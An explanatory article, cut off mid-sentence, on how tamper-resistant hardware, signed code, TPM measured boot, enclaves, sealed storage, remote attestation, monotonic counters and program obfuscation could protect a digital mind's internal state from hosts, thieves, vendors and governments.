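# Tamper-resistant hardware and signed code as protection for a digital mind's internal state

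## What a digital mind's internal state is and who might reach it

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. The term covers emulations, which reproduce a particular brain's working (many writers call them uploads or ems), and AI systems, if any of them have minds. Such a mind would depend on a machine that somebody else probably owns, and an ordinary computer lets its owner read, change and copy whatever it stores. Tamper-resistant hardware and signed code are one proposed remedy. The hardware, designed to be difficult to open or alter, keeps the mind's data encrypted and releases the data only to programs with an approved digital signature.

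This worry long predates any machine that could give rise to it. Steve Witham (1993) raised it in *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?*, which he posted on 1 June to two mailing lists, one for extropians (who favoured life extension and the technical enhancement of people) and one for cypherpunks (programmers who promoted cryptography to protect privacy). He asked whether a process running in a computer could ever verify that it had privacy, how an AI could know, and how a person preparing for uploading could provide for it.

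To make the problem as easy as he could, Witham assumed strong public-key cryptography, truly tamper-proof computers, and an operating system with proven barriers between processes, in which a program can access only those objects for which it holds an unforgeable token. He also supposed that people could memorise things that nobody could decode from a dump of their upload's memory, and that the mind could move into a humanoid robot with enough computing power to run it. He still found the question hard because an adversary might copy the mind and torture the copy until it revealed the secret, with no need to decode its memory. A tamper-proof computer also reassures a mind only if the mind can tell it is running on one, which any answer to Witham has to address.

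### What exists today

No emulation of a person exists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it reproduces the causal workings inside a brain at some chosen level of detail. A model that matches only the brain's outputs is a simulation. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary.

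By that standard, work on the human brain has barely begun. The largest piece mapped down to its synapses, the contacts between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain, according to a web summary of the same report, Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. One co-author holds equity in Eon Systems, a start-up that works on uploading brains, and so has little reason to understate the field's progress. According to a 2026 review described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, a full synaptic map of a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic means. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* is more hopeful and predicts that a human brain will be emulated, probably in a few decades.

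The closest work so far to uploading a mind has been on the fruit fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded one. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука (2026), distinguishes the measured parts of such models from the parts their builders assume. In a 2024 model of the whole fly brain, only the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons come from the map. The modellers predicted the rest with other software or set it to a single value for every neuron.

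A larger map of a male fly's nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections, followed in September 2026. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, reported that outsiders were using it to play video games within days. One of them sent an electrical pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells whenever the fly took damage in Doom, which reminded some onlookers of torture. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies" and that the virtual brains are not conscious. The map lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, and in several of the demonstrations a flexible program trained on top of the map produced most of the behavior. Mineault seems right that no fly was uploaded. Still, the episode suggests that strangers might run a brain's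 data on inputs of their own choosing soon after the data are released.

People disagree about whether any existing AI system has interests that deserve protection. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that a sufficiently faithful human emulation would be conscious. They make only a tentative claim about present AI, which is that many popular accounts of consciousness and moral status are compatible with some existing systems having a degree of both. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an AI which differed from human beings in no morally relevant respect would deserve similar consideration, but this leaves open whether any current system meets that condition. If an AI model has no interests, tamper-resistant hardware and signed code protect only its developer's property and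 its users' secrets.

### What the internal state contains

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe a brain model as a set of state variables, a set of parameters and a set of rules for how the state changes. A state variable might be the voltage across a cell's membrane at this instant. A parameter might be the threshold at which the cell fires. The software moves the whole model forward in small steps of time Δt:

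s(t + Δt) = F(s(t), p, u(t))

Here s stands for the state variables, p for the parameters, u for the inputs from a real or virtual body, and F for the update rules. The emulation's internal state consists of s and p. F is the program, which many emulations could share and which could be public without exposing anyone.

Linssen and Koene note that the state is typically well defined only before and after each step. At those moments s and p form a complete and finite list of numbers, and anyone who writes that list to a disk has saved the mind. They also describe simulation software as providing interfaces for reading out the state and for supplying stimuli. Researchers need both to test a model, so the software normally includes the access points an intruder would look for.

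A digital mind's internal state would be large. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and about 10^19 arithmetic operations a second. A thief with a connection of ten gigabits a second would need between nine days and four weeks to transfer that much data. But the size also makes the mind harder to protect, because a mind spread over thousands of chips needs protection on every chip and on the cables between them.

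The internal state of a current AI model has three parts. The weights are the numbers set during training, and every running copy of the model uses the same ones. The activations are the intermediate values the computer calculates while processing an input. Stored memory is whatever the system keeps between sessions, often as plain text. Someone who steals the weights can start any number of fresh copies, whereas stealing the activations and stored memory exposes one particular history, including what users confided. These parts are harder to separate in a brain emulation, because learning changes the connections themselves and the same numbers hold both personal history and general ability.

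### Five kinds of access

*Reading* means accessing the contents of the internal state. A host, the party with physical or administrative control of the computer, could search an emulation's memory for a password or its friends' names if someone had worked out how the brain encodes such information. The host could read an AI system's stored text without decoding it.

*Writing* is the power to change a digital mind's internal state. Bostrom and Shulman expect electronic interventions that directly reprogram a digital mind's goals and reward systems, and they mention governments that would use mental modification to instil loyalty. A skilfully edited mind might defend the edit, since its new motives would give it reason to keep them.

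Running the mind requires neither of these. Someone who cannot read the data but can start the program still chooses its inputs and speed. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If so, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through nearly three years in a day, and an owner who left it running without input over a weekend would subject it to more than five years of solitary confinement.

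*Copying* a digital mind can create more victims. Bostrom and Shulman hold that software piracy can amount to kidnapping when the software is a person, and that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. On that view, a secret copy that somebody mistreats is an additional victim, whatever happens to the original. Copying can also cause economic harm, because a group of copies may live by selling skills that a single theft would make freely available.

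One idea from online discussions is an emulation that nobody can physically copy, with an interface to its own experience that makes it immune to coercion, so that a hostile party could only delete it. However, the computer scientists Tygar and Yee pointed out, in the context of electronic money, that anyone who holds stored data can duplicate it, however the software interprets it. Hardware might still make the duplicate useless by encrypting the data and keeping the key inside one chip. Immunity to coercion would seem to require that nobody could understand the emulation's code well enough to bypass the interface, which depends more on cryptography than on hardware. Paul Christiano's scheme in *Secure homes for digital people* is an attempt at this kind of protection.

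*Rewinding* means restoring a mind to an earlier saved state and running it again, perhaps with different inputs. Tygar and Yee describe a dishonest customer who records his computer's state before spending electronic money, then restores that state and spends the money again. An interrogator could similarly threaten a digital prisoner, note the response, restore the state from before the threat and try another, and the prisoner would not remember the earlier attempts. Bostrom and Shulman describe a parallel version, in which an attacker experiments on exact copies to find psychological weaknesses, then uses the perfected method on all the others. Encryption alone does not prevent rewinding, because last week's encrypted file is still valid. The protection must also include freshness, a guarantee that the data read back are the latest version written.

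Deletion is missing from the list because no arrangement on somebody else's machine can rule it out. The host can always cut the power.

### Thief, host, vendor and state

A thief has no rightful access and has to break in over a network or steal equipment. Emulations would give thieves and armies an unusual motive. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a conqueror could take over a country's production by hacking or replacing its digital population, which leaves the hardware intact, whereas massacring a human population destroys that production.

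The host can read a digital mind's internal state without breaking in, because on an ordinary machine the operating system can inspect every program's memory, and the administrator controls the operating system. Tygar and Yee reasoned that without assurance about the operating system, nobody can be sure that what a program holds in memory is private. The host can also take the machine apart over months with no witness present. Most of the difficulty of protecting a digital mind comes from defending it against the host, since defences against thieves usually assume that the owner of the building is on the defenders' side.

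A vendor makes the protective hardware and usually holds the keys that all later checks depend on. It may never see the machine again after the sale, but if it signs a malicious program, or vouches for a chip that is not what it appears to be, the hardware will give whoever holds that program access to the mind's internal state. A cloud company that designs its own chips is both vendor and host, so trust is not divided between the two.

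A government can compel the other parties by law or by force, so it may be able to use all of their powers. It is also the most likely protector of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman argue that digital minds "could be helplessly and invisibly created, imprisoned, severely mistreated" inside a computer, so society has to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house them, including privately owned machines. To reconcile inspection with privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would get full access, report only whether a crime is in progress, and then discard its memory of the visit. Hardware that shuts out every government would also block one trying to rescue a mistreated mind, and a sadist could use it to hide a captive.

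In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risks emulation poses to the wider world depend on the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. They argue that publishing emulation technology openly makes it safer if computers can be secured, but may be the more dangerous course if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively lean towards the view that computers can be secured, and so towards open-source development.

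They write about catastrophe for society and treat the privacy of the individual emulation as a background concern at most. Their argument is conditional, and it identifies the variable without measuring it. But signature-checked execution, in which the machine runs only approved code, bears directly on that variable. A thief gains no processor time from a stolen computer that won't run the thief's programs, and a stolen mind is of little use without a machine that will run it.

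### The cryptographic terms

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function takes data of any length and returns a string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different hash, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A petabyte of brain state would have a 32-byte hash, and comparing it with a hash computed later would reveal any alteration. A hash does not keep the file secret or show who made it.

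*Encryption* hides data by scrambling them with a key, a long random number, so that only a holder of the key can recover them. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, too many for any computer to try. Encrypting a disk protects a digital mind only while it is switched off, because an ordinary processor cannot compute on scrambled numbers. The processor has to decrypt s and p before taking the next step in the equation above, so the mind is exposed somewhere in the machine for as long as it is thinking.

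The simplest encryption systems use the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. *Public-key* cryptography uses a secret key, which its owner never reveals, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the secret key can decrypt it. If a chip generated its own pair of keys and kept the secret one inside, a person could send an emulation's data to that chip without the courier or the host being able to read it.

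The key pair can also be used to make a *digital signature*. The signer computes a file's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file and that it has not changed since. A valid signature on a program is evidence only that the key holder approved it. The program may still contain mistakes, the signer may have been careless or under threat, and an old version with a known flaw has a signature as valid as the new version's.

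All these methods depend on a *trusted computing base*, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" here means that the protection depends on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. For an emulation behind signed code, the base would include the processor, the low-level software that starts it, the circuits that guard the keys, and the emulation program itself, which handles the mind unencrypted at every step. Engineers try to keep the base small because a flaw in any part can defeat the protection. Witham assumed a flawless trusted computing base when he assumed tamper-proof computers and an operating system with proven barriers.

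## How hardware and signatures decide which programs can read the data

Suppose an emulation's state variables and parameters, the s and p of the update equation, are stored on disks in a host's data centre and encrypted with a 256-bit data key. Emulator version 1, the program that runs the mind, needs this key each time it starts. Any other program with the key could also read the data, so the protection depends on how the machine controls which programs get the key.

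The host owns the machine and can try four things. It can load a memory reader, a program that copies whatever another program holds in memory. It can also copy the encrypted disks to another machine, install a signed version 2 of the emulator, or restore the disks to last week's contents. Engineers designed the mechanisms below for phones, personal computers and servers, so applying them to an emulation is an extrapolation.

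### A chain of signature checks

An iPhone or iPad processor takes its first instructions from read-only memory, which Apple fills when it makes the chip and nobody can rewrite later. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, this first program, the Boot ROM, contains Apple's public key and uses it to check the signature on the next program, a bootloader called iBoot. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs and checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, in the same way. The Boot ROM is the root of trust, which the device has to trust implicitly because no earlier program exists to check it.

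On the emulation's machine, the kernel would add one more link to the chain by checking emulator version 1. The kernel would not run an unsigned memory reader. The host could write a more permissive kernel, but the bootloader would reject it, and an altered bootloader would fail the check in the ROM. The host would then have to attack the chip physically, obtain a signature, or find a mistake in a signed program.

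Only the first public key has to be in the hardware. MIT PDOS's *case study*, a set of course notes on the security of Apple's phones, explains that this lets Apple update the bootloader and the kernel without changing the root in the ROM. A mistake in the ROM is therefore permanent for that chip, and so is the choice of signature algorithm. A large quantum computer could forge signatures made with the algorithms most devices use today. Milburn (2026) reported in *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* that the latest specification for the TPM, a common kind of security chip, adds two algorithms intended to withstand such machines. The new algorithms don't protect a key already fixed in an older chip, so an emulation meant to run for a century would eventually have to move to a newer one.

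A failed check is also more serious for a mind than for a phone. When an Apple device fails one, it enters recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to another computer and restore the factory settings. An owner with a backup can put up with this, but for an emulation the same procedure would amount to deletion if it erased the only copy of the data key.

### Recording what ran

A machine can also use *measured boot*, in which it runs whatever the host gives it and keeps a reliable record of what it ran. The record is usually stored in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip built to a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. The latest version of the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2026.

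The TPM contains registers, each the size of one hash. Software cannot set a register directly, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only send the TPM a hash, and the TPM then replaces the register's contents with a hash of the old value joined to the new one:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is the hash function, || means placing one string after another, and the component is the program about to run. *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* (Haab, 2025) gives the general form of this rule. Engineers call the operation "extending" the register.

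Let B, K and E₁ be the bootloader, the kernel and emulator version 1. If the register starts at zero when the machine comes on, it takes these values in turn:

r₁ = H(0 || H(B))
r₂ = H(r₁ || H(K))
r₃ = H(r₂ || H(E₁))

The final value r₃ depends on all three programs and their order. If the host loads a memory reader M after the kernel, the register goes from r₂ to H(r₂ || H(M)), and loading the emulator then produces a value other than r₃. To hide M, the host would need an input that brings the register back to r₃, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for a sound hash function. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement because extending is a one-way operation. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the recording then begins again with the bootloader.

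The record is reliable only if each program's hash is recorded before the program runs, since a program already running could supply a false hash for itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published a general description of such schemes, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It describes a cascade in which the ROM measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can measure an application. The bootloader must have no way to change what the ROM recorded about it. According to the same document, a TPM does not collect the values itself, so another component has to supply them. Measured boot therefore needs an unchangeable first program, just as signature checking does.

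A machine that only records which programs it loads will still run the host's memory reader. The record protects the mind only because the hardware can make other things depend on it. A TPM can withhold a key unless the register holding the record has the right value, and it can sign that value for a remote party.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003), a digital-rights group, thought this was the better approach. Writing about "trusted computing", as the industry then called this kind of hardware, it argued that once programs are safe from one another, there is no security reason to forbid any of them. A machine that blocks bad software also needs somebody to decide which software is bad. By this reasoning, a host could lock the emulation's data to one emulator and still use the rest of its computer as it pleased.

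A thief may already have an unencrypted copy of a digital mind, a case EFF had no reason to consider. A machine with measured boot, which only records the programs it runs, would run that copy in an emulator the thief wrote, because the copy needs no sealed key that the machine could withhold. A machine that refuses unapproved programs would block the emulator, but the thief needs only one powerful computer that accepts any program. Refusal therefore helps against stolen copies only if nearly all powerful computers refuse unapproved programs. If signed code changes Eckersley and Sandberg's balance between attackers and defenders, it does so by refusing programs, which measured boot does not do.

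### Keeping the running mind apart from the operating system

Checks at start-up do not keep programs separate once they are running. On an ordinary machine, the host can use its administrator powers to start a memory reader while emulator version 1 is running properly, and so read the data key and the decrypted mind from memory.

The remedy is memory isolation, which EFF called "memory curtaining". Hardware stops programs from reading or writing one another's memory, and even the operating system cannot access the protected part. A processor feature that does this is now called a trusted execution environment. Intel's version creates protected regions called enclaves. Intel engineers described the design, while it was still in development, in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013).

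The untrusted operating system builds the enclave by loading pages of code and data into it. The processor logs each page's contents, position and security settings as it is loaded. When the enclave is complete, the processor fixes the hash of this log, which then serves as the program's identity. Changing one instruction of the emulator, or moving one page, would give a different hash. The program is loaded without any secrets, and the mind's data can enter only once the enclave is complete and there is proof of what it contains.

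Isolation also reduces the amount of software the mind depends on. Anati and colleagues point out that anyone entrusting a secret to a program on a TPM-based machine has to evaluate everything underneath that program. With an enclave, the trusted computing base shrinks to the processor, its built-in firmware and the software inside the enclave.

For an emulation, though, the isolated software is the emulator, which is likely to be a large program. If emulator version 1 has the kind of read-out interface that Linssen and Koene describe, and that interface accepts requests from the host, the host can read the mind without a memory reader. EFF warned that software flaws would still allow disclosures, and hoped only that isolation would limit the damage from each one. Isolation does little to limit the damage if the flaw is in the emulator, because the emulator holds the whole mind.

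### Sealed storage: the memory reader and the second machine

An enclave loses all its data when it closes. An emulation has to survive a restart, so its data must be stored on a disk, where a malicious user can inspect and alter it, according to Intel's *Video Series* on enclaves. Encrypting the data helps only if the key is also protected. EFF compared the usual practice of keeping the key on the same disk to leaving a safe's combination in the room with the safe.

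Sealed storage avoids keeping the key anywhere. The hardware works it out afresh whenever a program asks for it, from a secret in the chip and the identity of the program that is asking. Leaving out some further ingredients, this is

seal key = D(chip secret, program identity)

where D is a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs and reveals nothing useful about them. In Intel's processors the chip secret comes from tiny fuses that the factory sets during manufacture. According to Intel (2016), the company does not know one of the values in them.

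Emulator version 1 gets its seal key from the processor, uses it to encrypt the 256-bit data key, and writes the encrypted data key to disk. The petabyte or more of brain data needs no further encryption, since nobody can read it without the data key. After a restart, the emulator gets the same seal key from the processor, decrypts the data key, and resumes the mind.

If the host runs its memory reader in an enclave and requests a seal key, the processor provides a key that works only for the memory reader's own data, not the emulator's file. If the host edits the emulator to write the mind to an unprotected disk, the edited version also gets a different key and cannot open the file. EFF gave the example of a diary that only the program that wrote it could open. If an intruder altered the program, the altered version could not decrypt the diary.

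Next the host copies the encrypted disks to another machine and installs a genuine copy of emulator version 1 there. The program identity is the same but the chip secret is different, so the seal key is wrong and the disks cannot be decrypted. This protects the emulation against thieves as well as hosts, but it also prevents the emulation from moving to another machine. Backups in another building do not help if the processor burns out, because the key to all of them depended on that processor.

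Sealing does not prevent copying within the machine. Anati and colleagues state that any instance of the exact same enclave can get the seal key, so the host can start emulator version 1 twice from the same disks, and both runs will open the data. On Bostrom and Shulman's view of copies, the second run creates a second victim, even though the host has not broken any part of the scheme.

The 2013 design also lets a machine's owner block access to everything sealed on it, for example before selling it, by changing a value that the seal key depends on. Setting the value back restores access. A host could use this to suspend a mind for as long as it liked, though it could do the same by cutting the power.

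### Remote attestation: moving the key to another machine

To leave a failing chip, the emulation needs a way to transfer its data key to a second machine without revealing it to the host. Until the transfer, something must hold the key or have access to it, perhaps a trustee or emulator version 1 on the old machine. Before sending the key, the holder must check what software is running on the second machine.

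Remote attestation is designed to let the key holder check which program is running on the new machine before sending it the data key. In Intel's version, adapted to this example, the key holder first sends the new machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The emulator's enclave generates a new pair of public and secret keys. It then gets a report from the processor containing the enclave's hash, the identity of its signer, and a fingerprint of both the nonce and the new public key. Another enclave, supplied by Intel, checks that the report came from the same processor and signs it with a key that only genuine processors have. The key holder checks this signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the enclave's hash with that of emulator version 1. If everything matches, it encrypts the data key with the new public key and sends it. The host relays all these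 messages but cannot read the secrets in them.

The report includes a nonce because its signature remains valid forever. Without the nonce, the host could save a good report, replace the software, and then send the old report again. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is a signed timestamp, which requires a clock the protected program can trust, and many trusted execution environments don't have one. The other is an identifier that a central service periodically sends to everyone. They add that a machine's state might change immediately after it produces the evidence, so all three methods can only limit how out of date a report is.

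These mechanisms come closest to current AI in one use of attestation listed by Birkholz and colleagues, where a manufacturer wants to stop its customers from seeing the details of a machine-learning model on a device it has sold them. The device proves what it is running, and the manufacturer then releases the model or the key to decrypt it. The procedure would be the same for an emulation, but the interests it serves would be different, because in the machine-learning case the manufacturer is protecting its property from the people who hold the device.

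An attested hash identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. EFF explained that the hash lets people tell programs apart "without conveying any sort of value judgment", and Birkholz and colleagues write that attestation can show a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The key holder therefore needs a list of acceptable hashes, which some person or organisation has to choose. Before the hash of emulator version 1 goes on the list, somebody would have to read the source code, check that it has no hidden way to read the mind out, and confirm that it produces a program with that hash. If they miss a flaw, the flawed program will still pass attestation.

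The attestation signature is evidence about the software only if the chip is genuine and its signing key has stayed secret, and researchers have extracted such keys from real processors. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "root of trust" for components that somebody, usually the manufacturer, must vouch for because no evidence about them exists. EFF objected to attestation because it can be used to treat a computer's owner as an adversary, but an emulation on a stranger's computer would want it used that way.

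A human-scale emulation would also need far more than one report. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, such as a large network router. Each part of the device produces its own evidence, and a lead part collects it and reports how the parts fit together. A mind running on thousands of chips would be a composite device, and the key holder would have to be satisfied about every chip.

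### Version 2: approval by exact hash or by signer

The host's third move is to install emulator version 2, which carries a valid signature from the same developer as version 1. Whether version 2 can open the data depends on which definition of "program identity" version 1 used when it sealed the data key. Intel's processors support two definitions.

The identity can be the program's exact hash. A new version then has a different hash, gets a different seal key and cannot open anything the old version sealed. This problem is common when secrets are sealed to a TPM's registers, because there the hash covers everything that has loaded since the machine came on. wolfSSL's *TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM* (2026) reports that a secret sealed before an operating-system update fails to open after it, and describes this as expected behaviour that still creates an operational problem. A kernel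 upgrade or a bootloader patch could therefore lock a mind out of its own memory even if nobody had touched the emulator. If the emulator runs in an enclave, only changes to the emulator matter, because an enclave's hash covers only the enclave.

The processor can instead identify the emulator by its signer. The developer signs a certificate that contains the emulator's expected hash, and the processor checks the signature and compares the hash with its own measurement. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the processor records a hash of the developer's public key and derives the seal key from that. Version 2 of the emulator then gets the same seal key as version 1 and can resume the mind. TPMs have a similar feature, Policy Authorize, which releases a secret for any register values that the holder of a chosen key has signed.

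| What happens | Data key sealed to the exact hash | Data key sealed to the signer |
|---|---|---|
| The signer issues a repaired emulator | The repaired emulator cannot open the data | It opens the data |
| The signer approves a memory reader, willingly or under threat | The memory reader cannot open the data | It opens the data |
| A thief steals the signer's secret key | The thief gains nothing | The thief's programs can open the data on that machine |
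| The signer goes out of business | Version 1 keeps working, with its faults | Version 1 keeps working, but no more repairs come |

Sealing to the signer lets the developer repair the emulator, but it also exposes the mind to every future decision of whoever controls the signing key. Sealing to the exact hash rules out both the repairs and the exposure. Sealing to the signer may also let more programs read the data than a user expects. Intel notes that developers can use the signing identity to share sealed data between applications from the same firm, so a diagnostic tool from the emulator's developer might be able to open the mind as well. The simplest sealing function in Intel's toolkit for programmers uses the signer by default, so a developer who never considered the question would have sealed the mind to the signer.

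Anati and colleagues recommend the exact hash where old data should become useless once somebody finds a vulnerability. It is often the better option for a password, because a service can cancel the old password and issue another. Nobody can replace a mind's memories this way, and an emulation sealed to one exact program keeps that program's mistakes, including mistakes in the simulated brain that might cause it pain.

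An option between Intel's two standard policies is for version 1 of a program to check version 2 and then send it the data key. Intel's design lets two enclaves on one processor verify each other's hashes and set up a private channel, so this would work if version 1's developers had written it to do so. The rule for approving a successor would be part of version 1, where outsiders could read it and the signer could not change it later. The rule might require signatures from several independent reviewers, or the agreement of the mind itself. This seems to suit a digital mind better than either standard policy, but if a fault stops version 1 from running, nothing else can send the key.

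### Last week's disks

In its fourth move, the host saves a copy of the encrypted disks, waits a week and puts the copy back. Every check succeeds because the processor is the right one, emulator version 1 is the right program, and the data are authentic, having been written by version 1. The emulator decrypts the disks and resumes the mind as it was a week earlier.

Sealing alone does not guarantee freshness, so the host can replay an old copy of the data. To prevent this, the machine needs some memory that the host cannot turn back, usually a *monotonic counter*, which is a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down. Anati and colleagues mention such counters as a separate service that a program can combine with sealing. Even Paul Christiano's scheme in *Secure homes for digital people*, which relies mainly on cryptography, uses a counter.

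Each time the emulator saves the mind, it raises the counter by one and puts the new number inside the encrypted file. When it loads a file, it compares the number inside with the counter. If the host restores last week's disks, and the file contains 40 while the counter is at 47, the emulator stops. The counter can't be kept on the disk, because restoring the old disk would restore the old counter too.

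If the power fails after the emulator has raised the counter to 48 but before it has finished writing the file, the only complete file contains 47. A strict emulator will reject that file and lose the mind. An emulator that accepts a file one step behind the counter can recover the mind, but it also lets the host rewind the mind by one step.

The counter also doesn't stop an interrogator from undoing what has happened since the last save. If the emulator saves once an hour, an interrogator can load the latest file, question the mind for fifty minutes, cut the power and load the same file again, because it is still the latest one. Saving every second shortens each attempt but doesn't limit the number of attempts.

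To close this gap, the emulator could raise the counter as soon as it loaded a file, invalidating that file, and write a new valid one only at an orderly shutdown. Nobody could then load the same saved state twice, either to repeat an interrogation or to start a duplicate on the same chip. But any power cut would kill the mind. This would give a hostile host no new power over the mind, but an honest host could lose the mind to an accidental outage.

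As a less drastic method, the hardware could record a hash of every input before the emulator acted on it, using the same extending rule as a TPM register. After a crash, the emulator would accept only inputs that reproduced the record, so the mind would relive the interval exactly. This works only if the emulation always responds to the same inputs in the same way and somebody has kept the inputs.

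Rewinding also weakens the protection that updates bring. When a developer fixes a security flaw, Intel's design lets them raise a security version number used to derive the seal key. A program can get the keys for its own number and lower ones, but not for higher ones. If the host reinstalls the flawed version, that version cannot open anything the fixed one sealed under the higher number.

The host can still reinstall version 1 and restore the disks from before the update. Version 1 will get the old seal key, which it is authorized to use. The counter may not help, because in this arrangement the emulator itself compares the numbers, and a flaw serious enough to give the host control of the emulator also lets the host skip the comparison. An update therefore protects the mind from the day it is installed, but anyone who kept an older copy of the disks and has access to the same processor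 can attack the mind as it was when the copy was made.

### A fuse in place of a signature

A much simpler design uses no signatures. The makers build a chip that contains both the processor and the memory for one mind, load the mind, and blow a fuse that permanently cuts off outside write access to that memory. The mind can still learn, because its own update rules can change the memory. The chip accepts no updates from outside, so a developer's signature cannot authorize a harmful one. The host cannot edit the mind or restore an earlier state to that chip.

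The fuse does not stop anyone from reading the memory. If reading is unrestricted, the host can leave the original intact, copy its whole state and run the copy on ordinary hardware. Nothing there prevents the host from editing, rewinding or duplicating the copy at will.

The fuse also doesn't control the inputs that the mind has to receive, or show whether the makers altered the mind before blowing the fuse. It works far better for a single chip than for the thousands that a human-scale emulation would probably need, because those chips would have to write data to one another constantly.

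Blowing a second fuse to cut off reading would prevent copying even when the mind wanted a copy. The mind could then have no backup and would die with its chip. A less restrictive design would let the chip release its state only with the mind's consent. The mind would then need to know that the copy was going to another chip of the same kind and not to an ordinary computer. Remote attestation is the established way to check this, but the simple chip would then need a secret signing key and a manufacturer to vouch for it, both of which the fuse was supposed to make unnecessary.

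## What cryptographic theory can and cannot guarantee

In every arrangement described so far, the processor decrypts the mind before computing the next step, so an attacker who defeats the processor can read everything. In his 2021 post *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered whether cryptography could protect an emulation even from someone who has its complete code and owns the computer. He described a design that he thinks would work in principle but would be too expensive for anyone to run today. A commenter called it "a fun cryptography problem", and the website's curator wrote that such schemes were unlikely ever to become practical. The design still shows which protections mathematics could supply and which need hardware or a trusted person.

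### A mind and its home in one program

Christiano begins with a simple virtual environment he calls the home. The person inside controls its details, decides whether and how to hear messages from outside, has private storage and ordinary computers, and can pause for any length of time. They can also visit a world generated by someone else's server, limit what they experience there, and retreat quickly. He thinks the home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of operations a second without adding much to the total cost. That seems right if a human-scale emulation needs the petabytes of memory and 10^19 operations a second that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate.

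He then *obfuscates* the mind and the home together, distributes the result, and destroys any unprotected copies he can. Obfuscation turns a program into another that behaves the same way but whose inner workings nobody can understand. A host could hurt an ordinary emulation by writing signals directly into its simulated nerves, but in the obfuscated program the host can't find them. It can only send messages to the home, whose rules determine what reaches the person.

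Cryptographers usually obfuscate circuits, which take an input of fixed size and run once, whereas a mind keeps running. In an appendix to *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano handles this with an obfuscated controller that contains a secret key. Let S[t] be the mind's complete state after t steps, and let C be the circuit that computes one step:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

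Between steps, the host stores only S′[t], an encrypted and signed version of the state. To run the next step, the host gives the controller S′[t] and the next input. The controller checks the signature, decrypts the state, applies C, encrypts and signs the new state, and returns it with the output. If the host changes a single bit of S′[t], the signature check fails and the mind doesn't run.

Christiano leaves the security analysis as "an easy exercise for the reader" and admits that these are famous last words in cryptography. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) work on a more direct method, obfuscating Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program that can run for any length of time. Their guarantee covers only pairs of machines that a particular formal theory can prove equivalent. They also need weaker assumptions than earlier constructions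 of this kind.

### What obfuscation can hide

Ideally, an attacker who has an obfuscated program's code could learn no more from it than from sending the program inputs and reading its outputs. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) formalized this ideal for efficient attackers as a "virtual black box" and proved that no method achieves it for every program.

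Their proof constructs programs that reveal a secret to anyone who has their code. In simplified form, such a program contains three long random numbers, a, b and s. Given a, it returns b. Given another program, it runs that program on a and returns s if the answer is b. Anyone who has the program's code, however scrambled, can learn s by running the program on its own code. Someone with only the sealed box has no code to feed in and would have to guess one of the random numbers. For circuits, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

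The theorem rules out a method that can obfuscate every program, but it leaves open whether someone could obfuscate a mind. Few programs disclose a secret when given their own code. However, the computers in Christiano's home might run a program sent from outside, so the home's designer would have to make sure that nothing inside it reacted this way.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO, and this is what Christiano uses. Take two circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size that give the same output on every input. An attacker receives an obfuscated version of one of them and runs any efficient test D, which answers 1 or 0. The version of the definition in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026), which allows the attacker a quantum computer, requires that

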